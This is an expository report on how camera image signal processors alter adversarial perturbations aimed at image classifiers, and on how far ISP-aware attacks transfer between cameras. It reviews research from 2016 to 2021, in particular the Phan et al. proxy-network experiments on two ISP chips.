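# Adversarial perturbations computed through a camera's image signal processor, and how far they transfer to other cameras

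## How a camera turns sensor readings into the picture a network sees

An adversarial perturbation is a bounded change to an input, computed to make a neural network give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, an attacker alters the pixel values of a digital photograph so slightly that a person notices nothing, but an image classifier assigns the photograph to the wrong class.

A network in a car or a security system receives images that the camera has already processed. The camera's image signal processor (ISP) is the hardware or software that converts the sensor's raw readings into an RGB image, with a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel. An ISP smooths, interpolates and rescales, and each of these operations can weaken a perturbation, strengthen it or turn it into a different pattern. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) computed perturbations that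 take this processing into account for two commercial ISP chips. Since most ISPs have stages in common, an attacker might hope that such perturbations also work on cameras nobody modelled, but whether they do depends a good deal on what the stages do.

### From light to a RAW image

Light from the scene first passes through a lens, which always blurs the image. Diffraction and lens aberrations spread each point of light over its neighbourhood, and less light reaches the edges of the sensor than its centre (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021, *Mobile Computational Photography*). This blur averages nearby points of light, so it removes the finest detail from any pattern in the scene, including an adversarial one, before the light reaches the sensor.

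A camera sensor is a grid of photodiodes, usually one per pixel, which convert light into electrical charge. A photodiode measures the amount of light but not its colour, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of colour filters called the colour filter array. In the usual layout, the Bayer pattern, every 2×2 block has one red, two green and one blue filter (RGGB), though some car cameras use other layouts. The exact tint of the filters varies by make and model, so sensors of different models give different readings for the same surface even before an ISP processes them.

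A readout circuit turns the charges into digital values, typically of 10 to 14 bits, with some noise from the electronics and from the random arrival of photons. The result is a RAW image, the sensor's readings before the ISP processes them, with one colour value per pixel. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey of security research on the cameras of autonomous vehicles, that many sensor chips already correct defective pixels, remove some noise or adjust tones before sending the data to the ISP.

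### The stages of an ISP

*Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson, 2017) and *FreqAdapt* (2026), a work on object detection from RAW images, describe the typical ISP in much the same way. The ISP first subtracts the small reading that the sensor gives in darkness, fills in dead pixels and brightens the edges of the frame. The stages that matter for a perturbation come after these corrections.

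White balance multiplies the red, green and blue readings by separate gains, so that a white object comes out white whatever the colour of the light. Some cameras offer preset gains for sunlight or fluorescent lamps. More often an algorithm estimates the colour of the light from the captured picture. One simple algorithm uses the grey-world hypothesis, that the average colour of a scene is grey, and sets the gains accordingly (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025, *RAW-Adapter*).

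Denoising replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A plain Gaussian filter weights neighbours by distance alone and blurs everything equally. Edge-preserving filters, of which the bilateral filter is the standard example, add a second weight that shrinks as the difference between two pixел values grows. Phan and colleagues tested a version in which this second weight is a Gaussian with a width of 0.138. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a neighbour that differs by 0.06 keeps about 91 per cent of its weight, while a neighbour across an edge of 0.5 keeps about 0.1 per cent. The filter therefore preserves the outlines of objects but removes most faint variation between pixels, whether it comes from noise or an adversarial perturbation.

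Demosaicing estimates the two missing colour values at each pixel from neighbouring pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are interpolated. A common approach gives more weight to neighbours that resemble the pixel, to avoid blurring across edges. According to Delbracio and colleagues, most demosaicing algorithms in actual cameras are proprietary. Many of these also sharpen the picture and remove some noise.

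Colour correction multiplies the three values of each pixel by a 3×3 matrix that maps the sensor's own colours to a standard colour space. *Dark-ISP* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) writes white balance, the merging of each Bayer block into one colour pixel (a cruder step than demosaicing) and colour correction as three matrices, and multiplies them into a single 3×4 matrix P. When the parameters of these steps stay fixed, a change δ in the four RAW values of a block changes the output by Pδ in every picture.

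Tone mapping compresses the wide range of the sensor into the 8 or 10 bits per colour of an ordinary image. A global tone map applies one rising curve to all pixels. In a local one, the result for each pixel also depends on the surrounding pixels, and Buckler and colleagues reported in 2017 that most modern ISPs used local methods. Even a global curve rescales a perturbation, by the curve's slope at the pixel's brightness. For the curve s = r^(1/2.2), a common approximation of the encoding in standard RGB images, the slope is about 2.3 in a dark area (r = 0.05) and about 0.5 in a bright one (r = 0.8), so the same change in the sensor readings comes out more than four times as large in the dark area.

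Sharpening restores some of the crispness lost to the lens, demosaicing and denoising. The usual method, unsharp masking, subtracts a blurred copy of the image from the original and adds a fraction κ of the difference back, giving u + κ(u − Gu), where u is the image and G is the blur. The same formula applies to a perturbation, so fine patterns grow by a factor of up to 1 + κ, while a uniform colour shift is unchanged.

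The last step is compression, usually to JPEG, which permanently discards detail. It may include chroma subsampling, which stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception*). Some systems skip compression when the image goes straight to a network, but many resize the image. Phan and colleagues, for example, shrank every ISP output to 224×224 pixels for their classifier.

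A stage is linear if the change in its output is a weighted sum of the changes in its input, with the same weights for every picture. An attacker can predict a linear stage's effect on a perturbation without knowing the scene. If the weights depend on image content, the effect also depends on the scene.

| Stage | Linear? | Depends on image content? | What a maker can tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| White balance | yes, for fixed gains | yes, if an algorithm estimates the light | the gains or the estimation rule |
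| Denoising | only simple filters | yes, in edge-preserving filters | strength, filter widths |
| Demosaicing | bilinear yes, most others no | yes, in edge-aware methods | choice of algorithm, edge weights |
| Colour correction | yes | only through the white-balance gains | nine matrix entries |
| Tone mapping | no | local methods yes, a fixed global curve no | curve, local contrast |
| Sharpening | unsharp masking yes | yes, in edge-aware variants | amount κ, width of the blur |
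| Compression | no | yes | quality, colour resolution |

In the pipeline of *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025), the colour-correction matrix depends indirectly on the picture. The camera has several matrices calibrated in advance and interpolates between them using the white-balance gains, which are estimated from the picture.

*A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) attributes most of the distortion of image detail in its baseline pipeline to denoising and demosaicing, with further losses from JPEG compression. Colour correction and tone mapping are invertible in that pipeline and preserve geometric detail. These results only partly show which stages do the most damage to an adversarial pattern, because they concern image detail in general. The pipeline also applies a global tone curve and uses neural networks for denoising and demosaicing,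 so the ranking may not hold for a chip with local tone mapping.

An ISP also has many adjustable settings. *POS-ISP* (2026), a method that configures an ISP automatically for a given vision task, varies the white-balance gains, the denoising strength, the amount of sharpening or blur and all nine entries of the colour matrix. Human experts make similar choices for commercial cameras. Delbracio and colleagues write that two manufacturers can buy the same ISP hardware and tune it differently, and that a manufacturer may even sell one camera model with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Two cameras with the same chip, or even the same model name, may therefore process a perturbation differently.

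ISPs also differ in the order of their stages. Phan and colleagues describe the two chips in the 2021 study in their supplement. The Movidius Myriad 2, a vision processor from Intel, applies white balance, denoising and a further filter to the RAW image before it demosaics. It then processes brightness and colour separately, applying local tone mapping and sharpening to brightness, and finishes with a global tone curve. The ARM Mali C71, an ISP for cars and other uses, first fuses several exposures, then reduces noise and applies a first round of tone mapping before it demosaics. A second round of tone mapping and colour correction follow. Both chips demosaic, but by the time a perturbation reaches that stage, it has already gone through different nonlinear steps on each chip.

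### Bilinear demosaicing and what it does to a pattern

The simplest demosaicing method is bilinear interpolation, and Phan and colleagues give it in full. Make three copies of the RAW image, one per colour, and in each copy set the sites of the other two colours to zero. Then slide a 3×3 grid of weights, a kernel, over each copy, and at every position add up the products of weights and values:

```
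red and blue              green

0.25   0.5   0.25         0      0.25   0
0.5    1     0.5          0.25   1      0.25
0.25   0.5   0.25         0      0.25   0
```

At a red site, the red kernel keeps the reading at its centre, because every other value it covers is zero. At a green site, it averages the two nearest red readings, which are either to the left and right or above and below. At a blue site, it averages the four red readings at the corners. The blue kernel works the same way, with red and blue swapped. The green kernel keeps the reading at a green site and averages the four direct neighbours everywhere else. The weights applied to actual readings always add up to 1, so a uniform area stays uniform.

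An example of this report's own, with invented numbers, shows the effect on a perturbation. Take an evenly lit grey surface on an RGGB sensor, with readings of 60 at the red sites, 120 at the green sites and 80 at the blue sites. White-balance gains of 2.0 for red and 1.5 for blue would bring all three to 120, a neutral grey. Now the attacker adds 8 at every red site and subtracts 8 at every blue site. In the RAW image this is a pattern at the scale of single pixels, with 68, 120, 120 and 72 in each block. Interpolation gives every pixel, whatever its own filter, a red value of 68, a green value of 120 and a blue value of 72. The pixel-scale pattern has gone, and in its place there is a uniform colour shift of +8 in red and −8 in blue. White balance enlarges the shift to +16 and −12, and the grey surface comes out as (136, 120, 108), slightly too warm. (White balance may also come first.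 Both steps are linear and each gain concerns one colour only, so the order makes no difference here.)

A limit of 8 on the RAW change has thus allowed a change of 16 in the picture.

Other patterns survive less well. If the attacker alternately adds and subtracts 8 at neighbouring red sites, in a chessboard pattern, the red sites keep their +8 or −8, but the positive and negative neighbours cancel exactly at all other pixels. Only one pixel in four still carries the perturbation, and shrinking the image to the network's input size will average most of that away.

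White balance can remove the uniform shift. If the grey surface fills the frame and the camera follows the grey-world hypothesis, the algorithm computes new gains, 120/68 and 120/72, and the picture is neutral again. If the shift covered only a small patch in a large scene, the gains would hardly change and the shift would remain. The effect also depends on where the mosaic begins. On a sensor whose top-left site is green, with red beside it, the same +8 and −8 both fall on green sites and produce a faint green texture instead of a colour shift. A RAW perturbation made for one camera can therefore have almost no effect on another with the same Bayer pattern and bilinear kernels, because their mosaics are offset by one pixel.

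### How an attacker computes a perturbation, and what the ISP gets in the way of

Real perturbations are less regular than these, because an optimisation procedure chooses them value by value. Phan and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which they take from a 2017 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Let x be the input, f the system that turns it into class probabilities, and t the wrong class that the attacker wants. The loss L, here the cross-entropy, is a number that falls as f gives t a higher probability. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that

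minimises L(f(x + δ), t) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The l-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change at any single value. Under this bound every value may move by up to ε, all of them at once if need be, and none may move further. The attacker starts from a random δ within the bound and repeats the update

δ ← δ − α · sgn(∇_δ L(f(x + δ), t)).

The gradient ∇_δ L gives the rate at which the loss would change if each input value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value moves by the step size α towards a lower loss. After each step, the attacker projects δ back into the allowed range by setting any component outside −ε to ε to the nearer limit. Phan and colleagues' formula leaves this projection implicit. The attacker also keeps x + δ within the values that an image can hold. An attacker who will accept any wrong class can instead raise the loss for the original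 class.

When x is the image that enters the network, an attacker who has the network can easily compute the gradient. With a camera in between, f consists of an ISP h followed by a classifier g, and the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors. The first is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel of the RGB image, which the attacker can compute from the network. The second is the derivative of each RGB pixel with respect to each RAW value. For a bilinear demosaicing program, the kernels above give this second factor. PGD needs both factors to choose the direction of each step, but a hardware ISP takes a RAW image and returns only a picture, without derivatives. The attacker can't derive them from the ISP's algorithms either, because the manufacturer keeps those secret, and operations such as rounding to 8 bits have a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

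An attacker could in principle estimate the gradient by repeatedly changing the input, running the camera and recording the output. Phan and colleagues judged this impractical because it needs a few thousand queries per image, and each query took 3 to 5 seconds on their set-up. At 3,000 queries of 3 seconds each, one image would take two and a half hours, and their test set of 1,000 images would take more than a hundred days. They instead trained an ISP proxy, a differentiable network that imitates the ISP, so that the attacker could use the proxy's gradients.

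### Three places of entry

The perturbation has to get into the pipeline somewhere, and the choice decides which parts of the camera it passes through.

An attacker who can write to the RAW file changes individual sensor readings after the lens, filters and noise have affected them. In their main experiment, Phan and colleagues photographed images on a monitor, added δ to the captured RAW data, and ran the sum through the ISP. They set ε to 2,000 on a 16-bit scale, about 3 per cent of the full range. Outside a laboratory, the attacker would have to get between the sensor and the processor. This has some precedent, as Kühr and colleagues list a study in which attackers injected manipulated image data on the physical connection between a camera and its processing device. But anyone with that much access could send a different picture, so the RAW attack is arguably more valuable for measuring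 what ISPs do to perturbations than as a threat.

In a displayed-image attack, the attacker controls a monitor or projector within the camera's field of view, and the light passes through the lens, colour filters, sensor and ISP. The attack itself requires no access to the camera's electronics, but preparing it may. Phan and colleagues trained their proxy on captures from the camera they meant to fool. For displayed images they used an ε of 0.08, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, because part of the perturbation is lost between the screen and the sensor. Their camera stood on a tripod, aligned with the centre of the monitor, which is a more favourable setup than most attackers could count on.

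A printed object requires the least access. The attacker puts a sticker, a poster or a 3D-printed model where the camera will pass, and needs no power supply or connection. Later work mainly uses the adversarial patch, a visible printed pattern that is confined to one area and computed to mislead a network that sees it through a camera. The attacker cannot control the lighting, distance or viewing angle, and the pattern can contain only colours that a printer can produce. Printed attacks appear in the 2021 study only as earlier work by others. The study's results concern faint perturbations of whole images and may not hold for a conspicuous patch seen from across a street.

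### Three kinds of transfer

A perturbation transfers if it was made for one system and also works on another. Most researchers who study transfer vary the network, giving the same digital image to two classifiers. Perturbations computed from one network's gradients often work poorly on the other. Phan and colleagues mention this difficulty as well known but do not investigate it.

The experiment sends the same RAW image through two ISPs and gives both results to the same classifier, so any difference in the outcome comes from the processing. The success rate is the share of attacked images that the attacked pipeline assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The transfer rate is the share that another pipeline assigns to any wrong class. The second test is easier to pass, so comparing the two rates makes transfer look somewhat better than it is.

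Switching cameras changes the lens, filters, sensor, noise, and the ISP and its tuning all at once, but changing the lens alone can make many attacks fail. In one experiment, Phan and colleagues computed perturbations of displayed images for one of two lenses, a commercial Fujinon model and a simpler design called a Cooke triplet, both used with a Mali C71 ISP. Attacks made for the Fujinon lens reached the chosen class in 96.7 per cent of cases through that lens, and the classifier got 41.4 per cent of the same images wrong through the triplet. For attacks made for the triplet, the corresponding figures were 95.9 per cent through the triplet and 34.3 per cent through the Fujinon lens. More than half of the attacks failed on the other lens even though the ISP was identical, so sharing an ISP is not enough for attacks to transfer between cameras.

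What the attacker knows about the second camera also matters. A black-box camera is one whose internal processing the attacker cannot inspect or differentiate, but the attacker may still be able to run images through it. Phan and colleagues treated the Myriad 2 and the Mali C71 as black boxes, yet they could feed RAW images to both chips and record the outputs, and their supplement reports 4,200 training images for the proxies. An attacker who has never seen the camera cannot collect such data. The 2021 transfer rates are closer to this second case than the training procedure suggests, because a perturbation computed for one ISP, with no condition on the others, uses no information about them. However, all the ISPs received their RAW images from the same sensor.

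## From leaving the camera out to attacking through it, 2016 to 2021

In the earliest research on adversarial perturbations of neural networks, the attacker fed the altered image directly to the network. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) added a camera between the two, but deliberately ignored it when computing the perturbations. They printed the altered images, photographed the prints with a phone and counted how many still fooled the classifier.

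### Perturbations on paper

Their classifier was Inception v3, a network for ImageNet, which is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared three ways of computing a perturbation. The fast method changes every pixel value once, by the full bound ε, in the direction that raises the loss for the correct class y:

x_adv = x + ε · sgn(∇_x L(f(x), y)).

The basic iterative method takes many steps of 1 on the 0–255 scale and clips the result to the bound after each step. The projected gradient descent (PGD) that Phan and colleagues later used on camera chips is the same method with a random starting point. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but moves the image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so the network may classify a dog as an aeroplane.

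For each method and bound, Kurakin and colleagues printed 102 randomly chosen images on an office printer and photographed the sheets by hand in ordinary indoor light. A program used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and cut out the images. The table below gives Inception's accuracy at ε = 16, the largest bound they photographed. The destruction rate is the share of successful attacks (images the classifier got right when clean and wrong when perturbed) that the classifier got right again after printing and photography.

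| Method (ε = 16) | Clean, digital | Clean, photo | Perturbed, digital | Perturbed, photo | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 85.3% | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 81.4% | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 79.4% | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The one-step (fast) attack lost almost none of its effect when the images were printed and photographed. The least-likely-class attack, by far the strongest in digital form, did worst. Accuracy under it rose from 1 per cent to 60 per cent, only 11 points below the figure for clean photos. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that iterative methods coordinate pixel values so finely that printing and photography disrupt them. A second experiment, which supports this, kept only images for which the digital attack had succeeded with at least 80 per cent confidence, expecting these to be the attacker's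 best choices. The fast method's destruction rate fell to 5.1 per cent, but that of the least-likely-class method rose to 87.5 per cent. Optimising hard against an incomplete model of the system can apparently leave an attacker worse off than hardly optimising at all.

To find out which part of the process disrupted the attacks, they also applied single changes to the digital images. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5 per cent of the fast and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20 per cent of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90 per cent of the iterative attacks. This fits what the stages of an ISP do, since a uniform gain preserves a pattern's shape while averaging neighbouring pixels alters it.

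Every image was also printed before being photographed, so the photographs don't show how much of the loss the camera caused. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), a later study with prints and an iPhone 13 Pro, identifies printing distortion as the major obstacle. The 72.2 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of a phone ISP's effect on a perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues treated their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by modelling the camera explicitly.

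### Averaging over viewpoints and lighting

The next improvement dealt with the scene instead of the camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted objects that fool a classifier from many angles. Their method, expectation over transformation, replaces the single image in the attacker's objective with an average over many altered versions of it. Let τ be a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, which the attacker draws at random from a chosen distribution T. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that

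maximises E_{τ∼T}[log P(t | τ(x′))] subject to E_{τ∼T}[d(τ(x′), τ(x))] < ε,

where P(t | ·) is the classifier's probability for the attacker's chosen class t, and d measures how different two images look. At each step the attacker samples a few transformations, applies them, computes the gradient back through each of them and moves x′ in the average direction. In practice Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a penalty on visible colour differences.

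For a 3D-printed object, x′ is the coloured texture and τ renders the object in a random pose. One texture was computed to make the classifier label a turtle as a rifle. The classifier labelled the printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and as a baseball in 10.

The distribution T behind these two objects includes camera distance, position, rotation, background colour, brightness and random noise. Each colour channel also gets its own gain of 0.7 to 1.3 and its own shift, mainly because the colours of 3D prints vary. The gains resemble white balance, so the method covers that ISP stage more or less by accident. Nothing in T imitates demosaicing, edge-preserving denoising, sharpening or local tone mapping, where the result at one pixel depends on its neighbours. Random noise can't stand in for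 a denoiser, which systematically removes faint patterns instead of disturbing them a little in every direction.

The turtle probably worked anyway because its perturbation was strong. Athalye and colleagues observe that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and a strong, coarse texture can also lose more to a camera's smoothing and still work. They state that the method guarantees nothing outside the chosen distribution, and they suggest that an expert could model the perception process more precisely. An ISP would fit into the formula as one more transformation τ, but the attacker has to differentiate through every τ, and a hardware ISP does not allow that.

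### Two attacks that modelled the capture

By 2020 two groups working with projectors had begun to account for the camera when computing perturbations. Projected light is distorted in more ways than a digital image is, and an attacker soon sees the effects of ignoring those distortions.

Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, shone a projector into the camera's lens from the side. Bright light reflects back and forth between the lens elements and forms faint polygons, called ghosts, elsewhere in the picture. Because the light source is a projector, the ghost can carry a pattern, and the attacker can move it over a traffic sign. They first projected shrunken pictures of other signs. When they added these pictures digitally at the resolution for one metre, a classifier for eight kinds of traffic sign output the intended sign in 98 per cent of cases against an empty background and in 95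 per cent over an existing sign. With the projector and camera, the figures were 41 and 33 per cent.

They then fitted a formula for what the camera would record:

y = γ · (ρ · I · H · δ/‖δ‖ + x), with γ = I_env / (I_env + I).

Here δ is the projected colour, x is the colour of the object behind the ghost, I is the light that reaches the camera from the projector, I_env is the ambient light and ρ is a fitted constant. The factor γ represents automatic exposure, which darkens the whole picture as the projector gets brighter. H is a 3×3 matrix for the combined colour distortion of projector and camera, and 100 pairs of projected and recorded colours were enough to fit it. The attacker needs a camera of the same type as the victim's but no knowledge of its lens or processing. Man and colleagues used this formula to compute patterns for a classifier they knew and reached success rates of up to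 100 per cent, depending on distance.

They also write that the formula, once fitted to one camera, worked for other cameras without refitting. This would help an attacker who wants a pattern to transfer, though these patterns were unusually easy to carry over. At one metre they consisted of at most 32×32 blocks, each usually several camera pixels wide, and Man and colleagues put no tight limit on their strength. Demosaicing barely alters a block of that size away from its edges, so the formula mainly had to model exposure and colour. It leaves out blur, although blur is plainly visible in their captured images.

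Fainter patterns needed a more detailed model. In *SPAA*, Huang and Ling (2020) projected subtle patterns onto everyday objects and listed the camera's internal processing among the things that can spoil them. Computing an exact gradient was impractical because a single optimisation step would have required projecting and photographing 196,608 patterns, one for each colour value in a 256×256-pixel, three-colour projector image. They instead trained a neural network, PCNet, to predict the photograph from the projected image. One part of PCNet warps the projected image to the camera's viewpoint, and another predicts the resulting colours and shading. Training used 500 pairs of projected and captured images, recorded in 3 minutes, and took about 6.5 minutes of computing. The attacker can then run gradient descent through PCNet and the classifier together.

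Huang and Ling compared this with a two-step method that first perturbs the captured photograph digitally and then works out what the projector would have to show. At similar perturbation sizes, averaged over 13 scenes, their attack made the classifier ResNet-18 output the chosen class in 92.3 per cent of cases, against 40.8 per cent for the two-step method. On Inception v3 the figures were 67.7 and 20.0 per cent. Some of the changes computed by the two-step method were ones that no projector can produce, such as a pattern inside a shadow that the projector's light does not reach.

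PCNet has to be retrained for every scene, and the attack is sensitive to the surrounding light. PCNet also learns the projector, the object and the camera as one unit, so we can't tell from the attack's success how much the ISP mattered. Phan and colleagues write that existing attacks ignore the camera's processing, which is true of the printed attacks of 2016 and 2017 but less true of these two. Their contribution was to separate the ISP from everything before it and to attack real ISP chips with perturbations at the scale of single pixels.

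### A network that imitates the chip

The tool for this came from camera tuning. In 2019 Ethan Tseng and colleagues published *Hyperparameter Optimization in Black-Box Image Processing Using Differentiable Proxies*, which presents a method for choosing the settings of an ISP whose workings are secret. As Phan and colleagues describe it, the method trains a convolutional network, which slides small grids of learned weights over an image, to turn RAW images into the pictures the ISP would produce.

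Phan and colleagues changed the design in a way that matters for the question of shared stages. Their ISP proxy begins with a fixed layer that does bilinear demosaicing, then passes the image to the trainable part. They found that this made training more stable and the result more accurate, probably because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere, while the red, green and blue sites in a mosaic need different treatment. Demosaicing first loses no information, because the bilinear kernels keep every original reading at its own site. However, both of the real chips denoise before they demosaic, so the trainable part has to make up for the difference in order.

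Because the layer is fixed, the gradients for both chips also pass through the same bilinear kernels, whatever demosaicing the chips actually use. Any resemblance between the perturbations for the two chips could therefore come partly from the proxies.

The trainable part is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in several steps, enlarges it again and passes fine detail across by shortcuts. This one, which Phan and colleagues describe in their supplement, halves the resolution three times and doubles the number of feature channels each time, beginning with 32. Training minimises the average absolute difference between the proxy's picture h̃(x) and the chip's picture h(x), known as the l1 loss:

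L = (1/(N·d)) · Σᵢ ‖h(xᵢ) − h̃(xᵢ)‖₁,

where N is the number of training images and d the number of values in a RAW image. Tseng and colleagues had added a perceptual term, which compares images by features that matter to the eye, but Phan and colleagues left it out. They trained on 4,200 images, with another 500 for validation, for 13,500 steps of 16 images each, or about 51 passes through the training set.

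At 3 seconds per image, collecting the 4,200 training pairs for one chip takes about three and a half hours, whereas attacking the test set by queries alone would take more than a hundred days. Phan and colleagues also considered querying only the ISP, because the classifier's gradient is known. But changing their sensor's 2.3 million readings (1200×1920 pixels) one at a time would take 80 days for a single step of PGD.

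These calculations depend heavily on the laboratory set-up. The time per query includes capturing the image, and Phan and colleagues cite a speed of up to 100 frames per second for the Mali C71. An attacker who could feed RAW data to the chip at that rate would complete 3,000 queries in 30 seconds. The case against query-based attacks therefore holds for their equipment and for most attackers who must photograph a screen, but not for ISPs in general.

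### Why a proxy can look right and still mislead the attacker

After training, the proxy's images looked much like the ISP chip's, but perturbations computed with the proxy's gradients often failed on the chip. In one example, the attack was meant to make a classifier label a photo of a snowbird as "Shetland". The classifier gave "Shetland" a confidence of more than 80 per cent on the proxy's image, but still labelled the chip's image "snowbird".

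The l1 loss only compares outputs, so a proxy can have a low loss and still misrepresent how the output changes with the input, which an attack depends on. In an invented example, an ISP leaves a pixel value x between 0 and 1 unchanged, and a proxy returns x + 0.002·sin(1000x). The two results never differ by more than 0.002, about half a step on an 8-bit scale, which is too small to see. But the true derivative is 1 everywhere, while the proxy's is 1 + 2cos(1000x), which swings between −1 and 3 and is negative for a third of all values. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it would push those pixels in the wrong direction.

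The training images make this worse because they are ordinary photographs, which contain few faint, regular patterns like those an attack adds. If a chip's denoiser removed such a pattern and the proxy let it through, the two could still agree almost perfectly on clean photographs, and the difference would barely affect the training loss.

The attack can also exploit errors in the proxy, which is itself a neural network. PGD searches for any change that makes the combined proxy and classifier output "Shetland". If the easiest such change relies on an error in the proxy, PGD will use it, and the resulting adversarial example will work on the proxy but not on the chip. Tuning an ISP's settings probably runs into this problem less often, because the images stay natural and an optimiser can adjust only a limited number of settings.

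### The local proxy

Phan and colleagues dealt with this by training the proxy on examples it had gotten wrong. They called the result a local proxy because it only has to be accurate near the images that the attacker wants to perturb.

1. Take the set of RAW images to be attacked, and connect the general proxy h̃ to the classifier g.
2. For each image x, draw a random bound between α and ε + α, where α is the step size and ε the bound of the final attack. Choose a random wrong class and run PGD against the proxy and classifier to get a perturbation δ.
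3. Send x + δ through the real ISP and store the result h(x + δ) next to the input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 M times for each image, with a new bound and class each time.
5. Continue training the proxy on the original images and these new pairs, with a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the initial rate in the first training.

The perturbed pairs contain the missing information about slopes. For a small δ and a smooth ISP, h(x + δ) is roughly h(x) + Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of every output value with respect to every RAW value. A network that matches the chip at both x and x + δ must also match the difference between the two outputs, which is roughly Jδ. A few perturbations cannot determine all of J, which has trillions of entries for a sensor of this size, but they correct the network's approximation of J in the directions that PGD took, where errors do the most harm.

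In the snowbird example, the classifier now labelled the real ISP's picture "Shetland" with 89 per cent confidence. The supplement by Phan and colleagues reports that the local proxy raised the success rate by more than 12 percentage points at every bound they tried, on both chips. For up to 90 per cent of images, the classifier's confidence differed by less than 0.1 between the proxy's picture and the chip's.

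To get this accuracy, the attacker must obtain the exact RAW images in advance and run perturbed copies of each through the target ISP. An attacker who waits for a car to drive past can do neither. The local proxy also makes queries necessary again for each image, though only M of them, far fewer than thousands. Because the procedure fine-tunes the proxy on the images under attack, the success rates below apply to those images and not to new ones.

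The general proxies were particularly inadequate for the targeted camera attack, which must fool one ISP and leave the output of others unchanged. In an earlier preprint, Phan and colleagues combined both aims in a single step. The version published at CVPR, a computer vision conference, alternates between one step for each aim.

### The experiment on two chips

For the main experiment, Phan and colleagues showed 1,000 ImageNet images on a 4K monitor and photographed them with a FLIR Blackfly S, an industrial camera with a Sony IMX249 sensor. Using a monitor let them automate the captures. Kurakin and colleagues had photographed about a hundred prints per condition by hand, and Athalye and colleagues had tested two physical objects.

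Four ISPs processed the RAW images. Two were the hardware chips, the ARM Mali C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, and two were short programs with known derivatives. The "Demosaicing ISP" applies only white balance and bilinear demosaicing, and the "Bilateral Filter ISP" adds an edge-preserving bilateral filter. The classifier was ResNet-101, with an accuracy of 76.4 per cent on ImageNet. Because each ISP produces different colours and contrast, the classifier was first trained a little further on ISP outputs, so that an unfamiliar look alone would not cause errors.

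They added the perturbation to the RAW data after capture, so only the ISP and the resizing that follows could change it before it reached the classifier. The earlier experiments with printed images in 2016 and projected patterns in 2020 could not separate these effects from those of capture.

The bound of 2,000 applies to sensor values of 12 bits that the camera stretches to a 16-bit scale. To compare it with the usual bounds on RGB images, multiply by 255/65,535:

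2,000 × 255 / 65,535 ≈ 7.8.

This is numerically almost the same as 8 out of 255, which Phan and colleagues call the standard value for digital images, but the comparison is rough because tone mapping comes afterwards. With the tone curve from the earlier example, a change of 7.8 becomes about 18 in the dark area and about 4 in the bright one. A perturbation within the bound in the RAW image can therefore easily exceed 8 in the image the classifier receives.

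Each attack targeted a random wrong class and ran for 30 steps of size 50, which can move a RAW value by at most 1,500. The starting point was random noise between −2,000 and 2,000, so the final perturbation still contains much of that noise, and the optimiser could not reach the full range that the bound allowed.

The attacks worked very well on the ISPs they were made for. The classifier assigned the attacker's chosen class to 93.5 per cent of images with the Myriad 2, 94.4 per cent with the Mali C71, 97.3 per cent with the Bilateral Filter ISP and 98.2 per cent with the Demosaicing ISP. The last two are differentiable programs, but the first two are chips that the attacker has to imitate with a differentiable model. The gap of roughly 3 to 5 points is only an imprecise estimate of what the attacker loses by relying on an imitation, because the chips also do much more to the image. When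 the same perturbed RAW images went through a different ISP, the classifier was wrong far less often in almost every case.

Both chips contain several denoising and similar filters, yet an attacker with a good enough local proxy got past them more than nine times in ten. These results contradict some researchers' hope that such filters could serve as defences, which arose because the filters destroy perturbations that weren't designed to withstand them.

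### With and without the camera in the model

The supplement contains one direct test of how much modelling the camera helps the attack. Phan and colleagues perturbed the image on the monitor instead of the RAW data, so the pattern had to pass through a simple lens (the Cooke triplet), the sensor and the Mali C71. The proxy now imitated this whole path, from the displayed image to the finished picture. They ran the same optimisation with the same bound of 0.08, or about 20 out of 255, once with the proxy and once assuming that the camera changes nothing.

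Without the camera model, 0.1 per cent of the attacks reached the chosen class. With it, up to 95 per cent did.

The lower figure, 0.1 per cent, is what an attacker would get by picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random, so the perturbation was no longer steering the classifier towards the chosen class. The classifier may still have been wrong in some of the remaining 99.9 per cent of cases, because a wrong answer other than the chosen class also counts as a failure for the attacker here. Kurakin and colleagues had counted every wrong answer as a success, and by that standard an attack without a camera model might have appeared more successful.

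The comparison also doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the ISP. Lens blur, the monitor's colours and pixel grid, and the reduction of the picture from 448×448 to 224×224 pixels may also have contributed. An attack that modelled only blur and a colour shift, in the manner of expectation over transformation, would have been a stronger baseline than one that assumed a perfect camera, and might have closed part of the gap without any knowledge of the ISP.

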